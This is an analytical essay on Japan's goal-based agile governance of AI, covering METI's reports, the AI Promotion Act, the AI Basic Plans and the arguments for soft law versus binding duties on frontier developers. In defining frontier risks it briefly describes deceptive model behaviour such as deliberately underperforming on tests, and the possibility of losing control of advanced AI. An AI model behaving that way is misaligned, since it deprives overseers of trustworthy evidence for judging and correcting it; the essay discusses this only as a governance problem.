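# Can goal-based agile governance manage the risks of frontier AI models?

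## Goal-based agile governance and how Japan built it

Goal-based agile governance is an approach to regulating technologies that change quickly. The state sets the outcomes it wants, lets companies choose how to reach them, relies mostly on guidance that carries no legal penalty, and revises that guidance often. A study group at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed the idea in three reports between 2020 and 2022, often using self-driving cars, drones and smart cities as examples. Japan's government then applied it to artificial intelligence, first through guidelines and from 2025 through a statute, the AI Promotion Act. In November 2026 the government outlined amendments that would add binding duties and penalties.

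People disagree about whether goal-based agile governance can manage the risks of the most capable AI models, partly because the name covers three choices that a government can make separately: whether to write goals or detailed rules, whether to make them legally binding, and how often to revise them.

### Goals, rules and legal force

Goal-based regulation, also called outcome-focused regulation, states the outcome a firm must reach and lets the firm choose the method. A prescriptive rule names the act, test or limit required of the firm. Soft law means guidelines, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty, while binding law is usually backed by a fine, a prison term or the loss of a licence.

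A government may want to prevent AI models from giving serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It could write that aim down in at least four ways. The wording in this table is invented for illustration.

| | Soft law | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A guideline asks developers to take suitable steps so that their models do not give serious help to a weapon maker. | A statute makes developers liable if their models give such help. Each developer picks its own safeguards and answers for the result. |
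| Prescriptive rule | An industry code lists the tests to run and the requests to block. Companies sign it if they wish. | A statute requires those tests before release, sets the score above which a developer may not release the model, and fines anyone who skips them. |

Each version has a weakness. "Serious help" is vague, so a company in a hurry may interpret it in its own favor. A list of tests is clear, but a developer can pass every test and still release a model that is dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. How often a rule is revised is a separate matter. A legislature can let a regulator update a binding list of tests every three months, and a ministry can leave a voluntary guideline unchanged for ten years.

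Japan had binding, goal-based law before it had any significant AI policy. METI's 2022 report on agile governance gives the example of plants that handle high-pressure gas, which the law in principle requires to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, a plant with real-time sensor data and an advanced risk management system has been able to run for up to eight years without stopping. It must still carry out the inspections, but it may do them while running.

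### Frontier models and the work of a regulator

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model, trained on a very large body of data, can write software, explain chemistry and draft a contract, where a specialised system does one job such as recognising speech. The category changes as models improve, and some governments have tried to define it with numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and one sign of such risk is training that took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government above 10^26, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. These compute thresholds are prescriptive rules, and they began to go out of date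 within a couple of years. *中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by two Japanese advisory bodies, the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会), pointed out that developers had begun to build strong models that did not depend on scale, and left open which features a law should focus on.

Three risks of frontier models matter most here. A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is faster or larger than overseers had planned for. Deceptive behaviour is when a model gives people a false picture of its actions, abilities or aims, for instance by doing worse on a test than it could. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm on a very large scale. The interim report includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the security risks of AI. A table in the report lists the existing Japanese laws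 that cover each risk of AI. It gives several statutes each for deepfakes, computer viruses and leaked trade secrets, but "none" for the worry that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AI that performs as well as people across many kinds of task).

Any regime that deals with such risks has to learn of a danger, judge it and act on it. In the bioweapon case, somebody with public responsibility must find out that a new model can guide a novice through steps that used to need a trained biologist. Somebody must then judge whether that help is serious and whether the developer's safeguards work, and somebody must be able to delay the release, demand a repair or cut off access. Much of the learning and judging happens through supervision, meaning a regulator's continuing examination of a firm, as distinct from writing rules or punishing breaches. Acting may need a backstop,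 meaning a fixed legal limit or power that applies when a firm's own judgement fails.

A capability jump mainly makes it hard to learn about a danger in time, since the danger can arrive between reviews. Deceptive behaviour makes judgements unreliable because the evidence may be false. In cases of catastrophic misuse, acting late may do very little good.

### METI's case against fixed rules

METI convened its study group in 2019 under Noriyuki Yanagawa, an economist at the University of Tokyo. Its members included lawyers, engineers and company executives. It studied "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a society in which sensors gather data everywhere, AI analyses it, and the results act directly on machines and people.

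The group's first report, *Governance Innovation* (2020), began with the conditions under which conventional regulation works. In this model, a legislature writes detailed rules, an agency checks on firms from time to time, and courts punish violations. METI thought this had worked well enough when society changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business stayed within national borders. Digital technology was undoing each of those conditions. In his preface, Yanagawa added that revising a law takes a long time in Japan, possibly because officials are so anxious to avoid mistakes. He also stressed that companies know far more than the state about what their systems do. He wrote that this gap was not new and that international bank regulation already assumed it.

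By 2022 the list of complaints had grown to five. Rules for a given business model are hard to write and soon out of date. Regulators cannot settle on one way to monitor very different systems. When several systems interact, or a machine decides by itself, nobody can easily say who is responsible for an accident. A single government cannot protect its citizens from a service that operates across borders. And ministries are organized around old industries, while new services span several of them. METI's example is an app that combines trains, buses and taxis into one journey and also handles payment, radio communication and personal data, so no single ministry sees all of it.

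These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The fact that rules go out of date is a reason to write goals and revise often, but a much weaker reason to avoid penalties, because a binding goal such as "do not give serious help to a weapon maker" does not go out of date the way a list of tests does. If companies know more than the state, the state could leave the decisions to them or compel them to share what they know. METI wanted a mechanism to bring private information into regulation, and the group's vice-chair, law professor George Shishido, wrote in 2020 that it was "not aiming merely for the easing of regulations". The group proposed goal-based *laws* that would secure human rights, fairness and safety.

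### The two cycles

The second report, in 2021, gave the model its name and its shape. METI defined agile governance as a model in which governments, businesses, individuals and communities keep analysing their situation, define the goals they seek, design systems to reach those goals, and go on assessing and improving the results through dialogue. Each participant runs the same sequence:

1. It analyses the conditions around it and the risks they create. Conditions include technology, markets and other people's rules.
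2. It sets goals in the light of that analysis, and balances them where they conflict.
3. It designs a system to reach the goals. "System" here covers technology, rules and organisation together: a filter, the terms of use and the team that watches for abuse would all count.
4. It operates the system, monitors it with real-time data where possible, and discloses to affected people what the goals are, how the system works, what risks remain and what remedies they have.
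5. It evaluates whether the system has met the goals. If not, it returns to step 3 and designs again.
6. It looks again at the conditions and risks. If they have changed enough, it returns to step 2 and revises the goals themselves.

Steps 3 to 5 form the inner cycle, which METI compares with the plan-do-check-act routine from factory management. The outer cycle, which METI added to this routine, runs through step 6 and back to the goals, and creates a standing duty to ask whether they are still right. A developer that wants to keep weapon makers from using its model might find, in the inner cycle, that users can get round its filter by rephrasing a request, and so build a better filter. In the outer cycle, it might find that its new model can plan laboratory work by itself, so a goal that covers only dangerous information is no longer enough.

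METI expected constitutional values to change slowly, through long public deliberation, and the goals of a particular service, such as a network of delivery drones, to change quickly. It placed "governance of governance" above the many separate cycles, with the job of deciding which risks belong to companies, which points need regulation and where shared infrastructure is necessary. In its model, regulation prescribes the level of the goals, businesses choose the methods, and customers, citizens and other market participants keep assessing what the businesses do. The state and industry jointly build the shared foundations, such as systems for proving identity.

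In its 2022 report, METI wrote that societies need to "tolerate failures" and learn from them quickly, because nobody can settle rules and responsibilities in advance under great uncertainty. It allowed an exception to agile governance where an accident would be extremely dangerous, as at a nuclear power plant. In such cases, regulation may lay down detailed rules. METI left open which other hazards qualify, and much of the argument about frontier models is over whether they do.

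The cycle also depends on honest assessment in step 5. METI listed methods ranging from a company's own declaration to outside audits and certification, and said the people concerned should choose among them according to how much trust the case requires. If they choose self-declaration, the rest of the cycle relies on the company's assessment of itself.

### Who does what, and why a company would take part

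Businesses have the central role. In METI's words, they move from "rule-taker to rule-maker": they set their own goals, help write and monitor the rules, and explain themselves to the people they affect. The government no longer writes the rules, checks compliance and punishes violations alone, but acts as a facilitator that brings people together and designs incentives. Citizens and communities assess the results and press their own values on both businesses and government. METI acknowledged that citizens were in a weak position. They have little influence between elections and often see only information that somebody has selected for them, and users can hardly find out what happens to the data they hand over. METI called for better access to data and better channels for participation, which were still plans at the time.

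Goal-based governance gives companies so much freedom that it needs incentives for them to use that freedom well, and these incentives are the most demanding part of the scheme. They start with disclosure. Japan's code for listed companies followed "comply or explain", under which a firm either follows a recommendation or says why it does not. Firms tended to comply on paper to avoid explaining. In a METI survey reported in 2018, 28% of responding companies admitted that they complied only formally and had yet to put some of the measures into practice. The study group instead proposed "comply *and* explain", under which a company would declare its own commitments towards a goal and then publish how it was meeting them.

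The group also wanted to change liability law. Under existing law, a company usually pays damages or faces punishment for breaking a specific duty, so its safest legal course is to follow the letter of the rules and do no further risk management. METI proposed strict liability for products whose behaviour is highly uncertain. An injured person would not have to show that the company was careless, which would give the company a reason to look for dangers the rules do not cover. Because strict liability alone might discourage companies from offering new products, the report combined it with a form of deferred prosecution, in which prosecutors hold back a criminal case while a company keeps certain promises.

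The law would make companies strictly liable, even criminally, for accidents involving such products. After an accident, the company would hand over information. If it could have foreseen the risk, it would also compensate the victims. If nobody could have foreseen the risk, the company would also cooperate with the investigation and pledge to improve the product and its own organisation, and prosecutors would defer the case. A company that refused to cooperate or broke its pledge would face heavy fines and could lose its certification. Insurance and public funds would compensate victims, and a shared store of data on accidents and near misses would let others learn from them.

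This scheme is much stricter than soft law. It lets companies choose their methods but holds them strictly to the outcome, with prosecution as a last resort. It also starts from an accident, which is sensible for delivery drones but works poorly for epidemics. Japan's AI policy kept METI's goals and its practice of revision but left out the liability scheme.

### How agile governance became AI policy

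METI had applied the model to AI early, with governance guidelines for companies that wanted to put general AI principles into practice. In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the AI Guidelines for Business, which remain the main practical handbook. They address everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, under ten common headings that include safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. They have no legal force. Version 1.2, of March 2026, added the risks of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and of "physical AI" such as robots, according to *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm network One Asia Lawyers.

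Abroad, Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework on its website, where developers can publish accounts of how they follow the code. One Asia Lawyers count 19 organisations in the first round of April 2025, seven of them Japanese, and 24 by December. The framework belongs to the "explain" half of METI's "comply and explain". Regulators can learn from these reports, but developers choose whether to take part and what to disclose.

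Japan had no statute specific to AI until the interim report of February 2025 led to one. The study group had met seven times and held hearings with 15 researchers, companies and others. Its report cited an international survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share among 17 countries, while 77% thought AI needed regulation. The report then compared the tools. Penalties make a rule effective because public bodies can compel compliance, but they may also hold an industry back, and a law that restricts people takes time to draft because it has to be precise. Guidelines can follow technology quickly and do little harm to innovation, but they rely on companies' own initiative. A statute that sets out duties without penalties is a middle option, and according to the report it could have some effect merely by stating the duty.

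The report concluded that legal regulation should be confined to problems that voluntary effort could not be expected to solve. Much of its reasoning depends on the observation that Japanese companies have a reputation for obeying the law scrupulously, so a new regulation might make them hold back from research and services more than it required. The same trait would make soft law work unusually well in Japan. Yet the report also notes that foreign companies provide most of the generative AI that people in Japan use, and it gives no comparable reason to expect them to be as scrupulous. To address this, it recommended that any regime cover foreign companies too, and that a law enable the government to ask companies at home and abroad for information.

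### The AI Promotion Act

The Cabinet approved the bill for the AI Promotion Act on 28 February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. It is a "basic law", a Japanese type of statute that sets principles and gives tasks mainly to the government. In *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum interprets it as a deliberate attempt to attract investment after Japan had lagged for years in both using and funding AI.

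*Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), the official English text published by Japanese Law Translation, has 28 articles and some supplementary provisions. It defines AI very broadly, as any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference or judgement, and has no separate category for frontier models or high-risk uses. The basic principles in Article 3 acknowledge that misuse of AI could assist crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright, and call for transparency in response. A handful of provisions matter for control over companies.

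Article 7 is the only article that places duties on businesses as such. It covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or who uses AI in business. They are to "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. Commentators differ on how strong the duty to cooperate is. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a common and weak formula in Japanese law. The official translation uses "must cooperate", and One Asia Lawyers point out that the Japanese wording is also stronger for cooperation than for using AI, so the stronger reading fits the text better. The difference matters little for enforcement, because a breach carries no penalty on either reading.

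Article 13 directs the government to draw up guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". This lets the Hiroshima principles shape domestic policy without making them binding.

Article 16 comes closest to a regulatory power. The government is to collect information on AI trends at home and abroad, and to analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests. It is then to use the results to give companies and others guidance, advice and information, "or take other necessary measures". One Asia Lawyers note that the Japanese wording means the state *is to* do this, not just that it may. Article 16 is relevant to each of the three tasks. The clause on trends could cover a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt, while the clause on cases covers harm that has already happened. The action it specifies is advice. "Other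 necessary measures" is open-ended, but the Act attaches no power to give orders to it, and no penalty. Japanese press reports suggested that the government might publish the names of companies in serious cases, though Article 16 does not mention publication. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this could deter firms in a business culture that prizes reputation.

Chapter IV creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, which includes every minister and is chaired by the Prime Minister. Under Article 25, it may request materials and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It may also ask anyone else, including private developers, to cooperate where it finds this "particularly necessary".

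The review clause, Article 2 of the supplementary provisions, requires the government to examine how the Act is working, in view of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures the review shows to be necessary. The statute thus provides for the outer cycle of agile governance, but it sets no date for the review, so the timing is up to the government.

Members of parliament saw some of the gaps and treated the Act's softness as provisional. The day before the bill passed, the upper house's Cabinet Committee (参議院内閣委員会) adopted a supplementary resolution (人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議, 2025). It asked the government to respect trade secrets and avoid asking companies for burdensome disclosures, but also to build a system that detects accidents early and to consider what effective measures it could take against foreign companies and companies that ignore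 guidance. If existing laws and guidelines could not handle new risks, the government was to consider regulation that is stricter for greater risks. The lower house's committee had made a similar request about new risks in April.

### Guidelines and plans under the Act

The government issued its Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. They set no absolute standard of appropriate AI. As One Asia Lawyers summarise them, each organisation should act on its own initiative, considering the purpose of its AI and its own role in society, and keep revising what it does through the plan-do-check-act cycle. Five requests are specific to research institutions and businesses. They should run AI governance across the whole life of a system with senior managers involved, be transparent with the people affected, ensure safety, prepare for breakdowns, and consider the interests of those who own the data.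 Under safety, a company should identify and assess the risk that people will use its AI for crimes or other illegal acts, and take countermeasures. It should also try to develop watermarks or similar ways to show that content was made by AI. The request about crime would cover using AI to make a bioweapon. It belongs in the top-left cell of the table above because it sets a goal, carries no penalty and leaves the method to the developer.

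Four days later the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, which Article 18 of the Act requires. The plan aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in. Most of it concerned adoption, development and skills, but its three principles included "agile response" and its four policies included leadership in AI governance. The government said it would revise the plan every year for the time being.

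The second plan came less than seven months later, on 14 July 2026. It opens by describing how much had changed since December, above all through AI agents that make plans, carry them out and correct their own mistakes. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, says risks have become "considerably more complex and serious", including chains of malfunctions that end in large-scale failure, unclear responsibility, and cyberattacks that an AI agent plans and executes alone. To address these risks, the plan sets out "responsible agile governance". The added word "responsible" refers to a combination of three kinds of response: institutional (the government keeps reviewing its laws and guidelines), technical (control functions are built into models through standards, and evaluators test against them), and organisational (companies follow new risks and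 make clear who is responsible for what).

In practice, the government would carry out its Article 16 studies in a "more agile manner". It would gather information about technical trends, incidents and evaluations at the Strategic Headquarters, and use it to prompt ministries to re-examine their rules. It would "fundamentally strengthen" Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that evaluates models, with more technical staff and a mission that includes evaluating highly capable frontier AI for threats to national security. It would prepare for criminals and terrorists who use AI, including those who seek chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously".

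Nearly all of this concerns learning and judging. The plan promises more information, more expertise and faster review. On paper, the revising half of agile governance was working as METI had designed it, since the government revisited its goals within months of conditions changing. For companies, the plan still refers to encouraging voluntary initiatives. A plan cannot create legal powers, so the government had to work with its 2025 powers until parliament amended the Act.

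### What the state could and could not compel

Under the Act as passed, the state could:

- request materials and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations, and ask private companies to cooperate where it found this particularly necessary;
- study trends in AI, and analyse cases in which AI had infringed people's rights;
- give a company guidance or advice, and remind it of its duty to cooperate;
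- write and rewrite non-binding guidelines as often as it liked;
- enforce other statutes, such as the Penal Code and copyright law, against conduct that those statutes already covered, with the penalties they already carried.

It could not use the Act to:

- force a developer, on pain of any penalty, to hand over test results or internal documents, or to give officials access to a model;
- make a developer test a model, or notify the government, before releasing it;
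- make a developer report a serious incident;
- order a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model;
- fine or prosecute a company for ignoring guidance or refusing to cooperate;
- hold developers of frontier models to stricter duties than any other business that uses AI.

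## The case for soft law that sets goals and revises them often

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who wrote several white papers on agile governance while at METI, gives the fullest defence of Japan's approach. According to *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he also heads Japan's AI Governance Association, which has nearly 100 member companies. He therefore speaks partly for the firms that the guidelines address.

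Habuka and the Japanese government base their case on a worry that Japan uses too little AI. The country is ageing and short of workers, and its people and companies have been slow to adopt the technology. According to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, who reviewed the AI Promotion Act with Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University, attributes the urgency to "the economic and social cost of AI going unused". On this view, a rule that keeps a useful product off the market also does harm. In 2021, the OECD recommended that governments make their regulation of new technologies more adaptive and more focused on outcomes. That recommendation also deals with enforcement, so it supports goals and frequent revision more clearly than it supports soft law.

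Four arguments make up the case, and each depends on something being true of frontier models.

### Detailed rules go out of date

1. AI changes faster than a legislature can rewrite a detailed statute.
2. An outdated rule blocks useful products and misses new dangers.
3. A guideline that states a goal stays relevant for longer, and officials can revise it quickly.
4. So the state should set goals in guidelines and revise them often.

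*Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* (Habuka, 2023) traces this reasoning to a 2021 METI report, which found no need "at the moment" for binding requirements on AI across all sectors. General-purpose models seem to strengthen the first premise. People use them in countless contexts, as Habuka and a co-author noted in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), so nobody can list the uses in advance.

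In early 2024, Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Cabinet Office's AI team both recommended new rules for large-scale foundation models, the broad models on which other products are built. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a small, cheap model that performed very well. Habuka notes in *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025) that the government's study group had by then already rejected regulating only large models. A law based on the 2024 proposals would have singled out large models just as size was becoming a worse guide to capability. Habuka also gives political reasons for the change of course. The new US administration had repealed its predecessor's order on AI, and the LDP had lost its majority, which made ambitious laws hard to pass.

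The argument holds only if the things a rule has to name change faster than anyone can update the rule. Compute thresholds and most lists of tests go out of date that quickly. This is much less of a problem for a duty to report serious incidents or to let officials examine a model, because neither depends on how developers build their models.

### How quickly Japan and the EU revised their rules

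Supporters can point to Japan's record, especially next to the EU's.

| Instrument | Binding on companies? | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business | No | Published April 2024; updated November 2024, March 2025 and March 2026 |
| Japan's AI Basic Plan | No | Adopted December 2025; second plan July 2026 |
| Japan's personal data law | Yes | Amendment under consideration in October 2025; enacted July 2026 |
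| EU AI Act | Yes | Proposed 2021; passed May 2024; amended 2026 |

In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) reports the first two updates to the business guidelines and calls the guidelines a "living document". Wang and Yokoyama add that the yearly revision of the Basic Plan continued after a change of prime minister.

The EU has had a harder time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as AI in cars, medical devices and public infrastructure, by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. ARC WATCHING's *AI活用と規制の綱引き* (2026) explains the move as a concession to large technology companies and the US government, which had objected that strict rules would hold back innovation. The EU then amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm White & Case.

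This comparison makes Japan look somewhat better than it should. A ministry can rewrite a guideline without a vote, while the EU was negotiating binding duties among 27 countries. The postponement also concerned particular uses of AI, while the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier AI, had begun to apply in August 2025. And if the Commission gave way to pressure, the delay shows that strict rules are politically hard to put into force, which is a different problem from rules going out of date.

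Japan's own record also weakens the link between speed and soft law. In July 2026 parliament passed an amendment to the personal data law that eased restrictions on using such data to develop AI and strengthened safeguards against misuse (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). The bill included financial penalties for companies that broke the new conditions. In 2021 the government began a much larger programme to change rules that required a human to inspect something, attend in person or be stationed on site. By the end of May 2025 it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 laws, regulations and official notices on its list (Habuka, *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, 2025). In December 2026 the government planned to review more than 16,000 further laws and rules to make room for AI (Ziegler, *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher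 Intelligenz*, 2026).

So Japan can revise binding law quickly. But most of these changes removed obstacles for businesses, and a duty that companies oppose would probably take longer to enact.

### Developers know more than the state

1. Choosing a good safeguard takes detailed knowledge of the model and of how people use it.
2. Developers have that knowledge, and officials mostly do not.
3. So the state should set the goal and let developers choose the safeguards.

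The second premise is easy to support in Japan. Ichikawa (2025), in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, writes that Japanese civil servants usually stay in government for life, so few officials outside two ministries know much about AI. The Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy, borrows most of its experts from those ministries for short periods.

In April 2026 it emerged that Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software by itself. Anthropic used this knowledge well, holding the model back from general release for security reasons. The Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党) cites the case in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) as a reason to strengthen Japan's cyber defences. The case also supports the argument for leaving safeguards to developers, since no Japanese regulation required Anthropic to look for the danger or delay the model.

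The argument covers frontier models in general only if developers know enough to judge the danger and every one of them is willing to act on that knowledge when doing so costs money. The example of one careful company cannot establish either condition. Habuka himself says that assessing the safety of advanced models remains difficult, and gives this as a reason why Japan had not decided to regulate them. But if the assessment methods are weak, developers cannot be sure of their own results either.

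A state that sets goals still needs expertise. An official who knows too little to write a good list of tests will also struggle to tell whether a company has met a goal. The LDP seems to accept this, since it wants to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office and build up Japan's AISI, with the British institute as the benchmark.

### Companies share more when they do not fear punishment

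1. The state needs information that only companies hold.
2. A company that volunteers bad news invites criticism or punishment, while a company that stays silent avoids both.
3. So companies will share more if the state asks for information in order to learn, and protects what it receives.

Habuka describes the situation in the second premise as "no good deed goes unpunished". He proposes that the government collect good practices, avoid using the answers to criticise companies, and limit who sees sensitive material. He argues from incentives and gives no data on how much companies disclose under different regimes.

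The reasoning is plausible for near misses and for failures that a company wants help with. It works less well if companies have commercial reasons for silence. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business association, opposes any rule that would in effect require companies to reveal trade secrets, including system architecture and details of training, in its comments on the draft second Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026). A regulator might need those details to judge a frontier model, and a promise not to punish anyone would do little to persuade a company to share them if it feared they would reach a rival.

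The argument therefore holds only if fear of blame is the main reason companies stay silent, and if nearly all of the few companies building frontier models choose to talk. If one refuses, the others cannot fill the gap, because they do not know what is inside its model.

The state could also solve Habuka's problem by protecting companies that report honestly and penalising those that refuse to report. Unlike penalties for the bad news itself, penalties for refusing to report don't punish companies for being honest. Japan already combines compulsory disclosure with dialogue for large online platforms. The law requires them to disclose matters such as the main factors behind their search rankings. METI then evaluates the platforms, and they make voluntary efforts to improve. The EU-Japan Centre's *Japanese policy and regulatory developments February 2026* calls this arrangement "co-regulation".

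By May 2026 the LDP had moved in this direction, asking the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, including penalties, against bad-faith companies that ignore requests under Article 16. It noted that governments in the United States, Europe and China had broader powers to demand information, and said Japan must not know less than they did in an emergency.

### Existing laws already punish most harms

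1. AI mostly makes familiar risks larger and rarely creates new ones.
2. Laws on privacy, copyright, finance, medicine and road safety already cover the familiar risks and carry penalties.
3. So a separate AI law with penalties would add cost and little protection. The state should fill particular gaps in existing laws as they appear.

Habuka disputes the view that Japan leaves AI unregulated. Firms that use algorithms for high-speed trading, for example, must register with the government, manage their risks and keep records. He thinks Japan differs from the EU mainly in what triggers enforcement. An EU provider can break the law by skipping a required process, such as setting up a risk management system. In Japan, the same process is only guidance, and enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred.

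That is a sensible way to handle a biased credit score or a leaked customer file. A court can identify the victim, the company can pay, and other companies can learn from the case. For frontier models, the argument holds only if an existing law covers the harm, that law applies to the developer as well as the person who misused the model, and society can bear the harm from the first case.

Habuka's own work casts doubt on the second of these. He explained in 2023 that a victim normally has to show negligence, which is hard when a system's output is unpredictable and its causes are obscure. Japan's product liability law makes claims easier but covers only physical objects, so it may apply to a robot but not to the AI program that controls it.

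The third is the hardest to satisfy. A prosecution after a biological attack would come too late for the victims. Wang and Yokoyama, who are largely sympathetic to Japan's approach, warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. The LDP now rejects waiting for serious harm before starting to write a law. Its version of "responsible agile governance" keeps soft law but adds early and continuous revision of statutes. This approach keeps frequent revision but drops the preference for non-binding instruments wherever guidelines are not enough.

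### Do Japanese companies follow the guidelines?

Soft law is useful only to the extent that it influences behaviour. Yoshinaga thinks it works in Japan because companies and ministries have long-standing relationships. A company that ignores a guideline risks damaging its reputation, losing government support and facing stricter regulation later. Leading companies also sit on the commissions that draft the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. She writes that many technology companies were already following the three earlier sets of guidelines that became the AI Guidelines for Business.

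Ichikawa agrees that most Japanese businesses comply with such norms, but adds that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors will not follow them. Neither author gives a compliance rate, which would be useful because METI found that some listed companies followed the corporate governance code only on paper.

The LDP reports that requests from the government and the party led foreign companies to make some improvements after their AI video tools produced material resembling famous Japanese works. Those companies wanted to do business in Japan, and everyone could see the copying. Both conditions may be absent when a dangerous capability has been seen only by its developer.

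The Japan Association of New Economy is less confident than Yoshinaga that concern for reputation will lead companies to follow guidelines. It wants self-regulation based on guidelines to be the norm from product planning to market entry. But it also asks for reduced liability for companies that follow the guidelines, because it says they otherwise have no incentive to do so. Habuka says compliance can already sometimes lower the risk of a civil suit, though most guidance is only reference material. If the association is right about its own members, concern for reputation alone will not lead them to comply.

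### Too fast to consult

METI's model depends on dialogue, but frequent revision leaves less time for it. In June 2026 the association complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft second Basic Plan. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines of December 2025. Habuka had also criticised the earlier study group's discussions as closed and not transparent.

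Supporters can reply that the public comment period is only one way to take part. According to Yoshinaga, the commission behind the AI Guidelines for Business included academics, lawyers, large technology firms, start-ups and civil society groups. METI revised its 2022 report on agile governance after public comments and published its answers to them. The association accepts that the law did not require the government to consult on the 2026 plan. Anyone who missed the deadline can try again at the next annual revision.

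These replies show that agile governance can include proper consultation. They do not justify the short deadline in June 2026, since a plan meant to last about a year could surely have waited another three weeks. Consulting through seats on a commission also favours organisations that officials already know. If a trade association with a policy department cannot gather its members' views in a week, a patients' group or a local community is unlikely to manage it. The short deadline may also weaken compliance, because in Yoshinaga's account companies comply when they feel bound by rules they helped to write.

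### Too vague to follow

According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the December 2025 guidelines recommend that everyone take a risk-based approach, involve stakeholders, govern a system throughout its life and respond to risk in an agile way. A developer could agree with all four recommendations and still not know whether it may release a particular model.

The usual reply is that detail belongs in supporting documents, which officials can change easily. The consultancy Timewell counts 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes in version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business. Japan's AISI publishes guidance on evaluating models and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Habuka thinks such clarification would help start-ups most, since they often lack the staff to work out safety measures themselves.

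Longer guidance has not settled the hard questions. The association asks how much human involvement phrases such as "human in the loop" require, and how that could work with AI agents that act on their own. It also finds that the government's April 2026 guide to civil liability for AI has too few examples to be of much use. Habuka describes a similar problem with the thousands of rules that once required human inspectors. The government made clear that AI may replace the inspector but did not specify which systems are good enough or who is liable if one fails, so companies will probably hesitate to use them. He recommends that the government first specify the level of risk acceptable under each law and then develop ways to test systems against it.

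That would make the goals usable but bring back some of the detail that agile governance was meant to avoid. The association already worries about the cost of keeping up with changing rules and with overlapping guidelines from different ministries. Its proposal to reduce liability for companies that follow the guidelines would make outdated guidelines a bigger problem, because a frontier developer could follow one, release a harmful model and owe the victims less than it would under METI's strict liability scheme.

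## The case for binding duties on frontier developers

The case for soft law depends on developers sometimes acting against their commercial interests, by reporting bad news, paying for safeguards or holding back a product. Supporters of binding duties doubt that companies will do this reliably, but disagree about what the law should require.

Supporters of binding goals would let developers choose their own safeguards but give a regulator the power to check the results and correct failures. Supporters of fixed limits want the law to set the tests a model must pass, or the level of capability or computing power at which a company must stop. Many of them also want officials to approve a powerful model before a company trains or releases it.

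### Why a promise may not be enough

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give three reasons why governments should not leave frontier AI to self-regulation. Competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, especially if they expect the winner to take the whole market. Other people bear much of the harm a model causes, and that harm could exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. And because the technology may change society deeply, democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop it.

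A voluntary promise is a weak answer to the first two problems, because a company can withdraw it when competition gets harder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures alone. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

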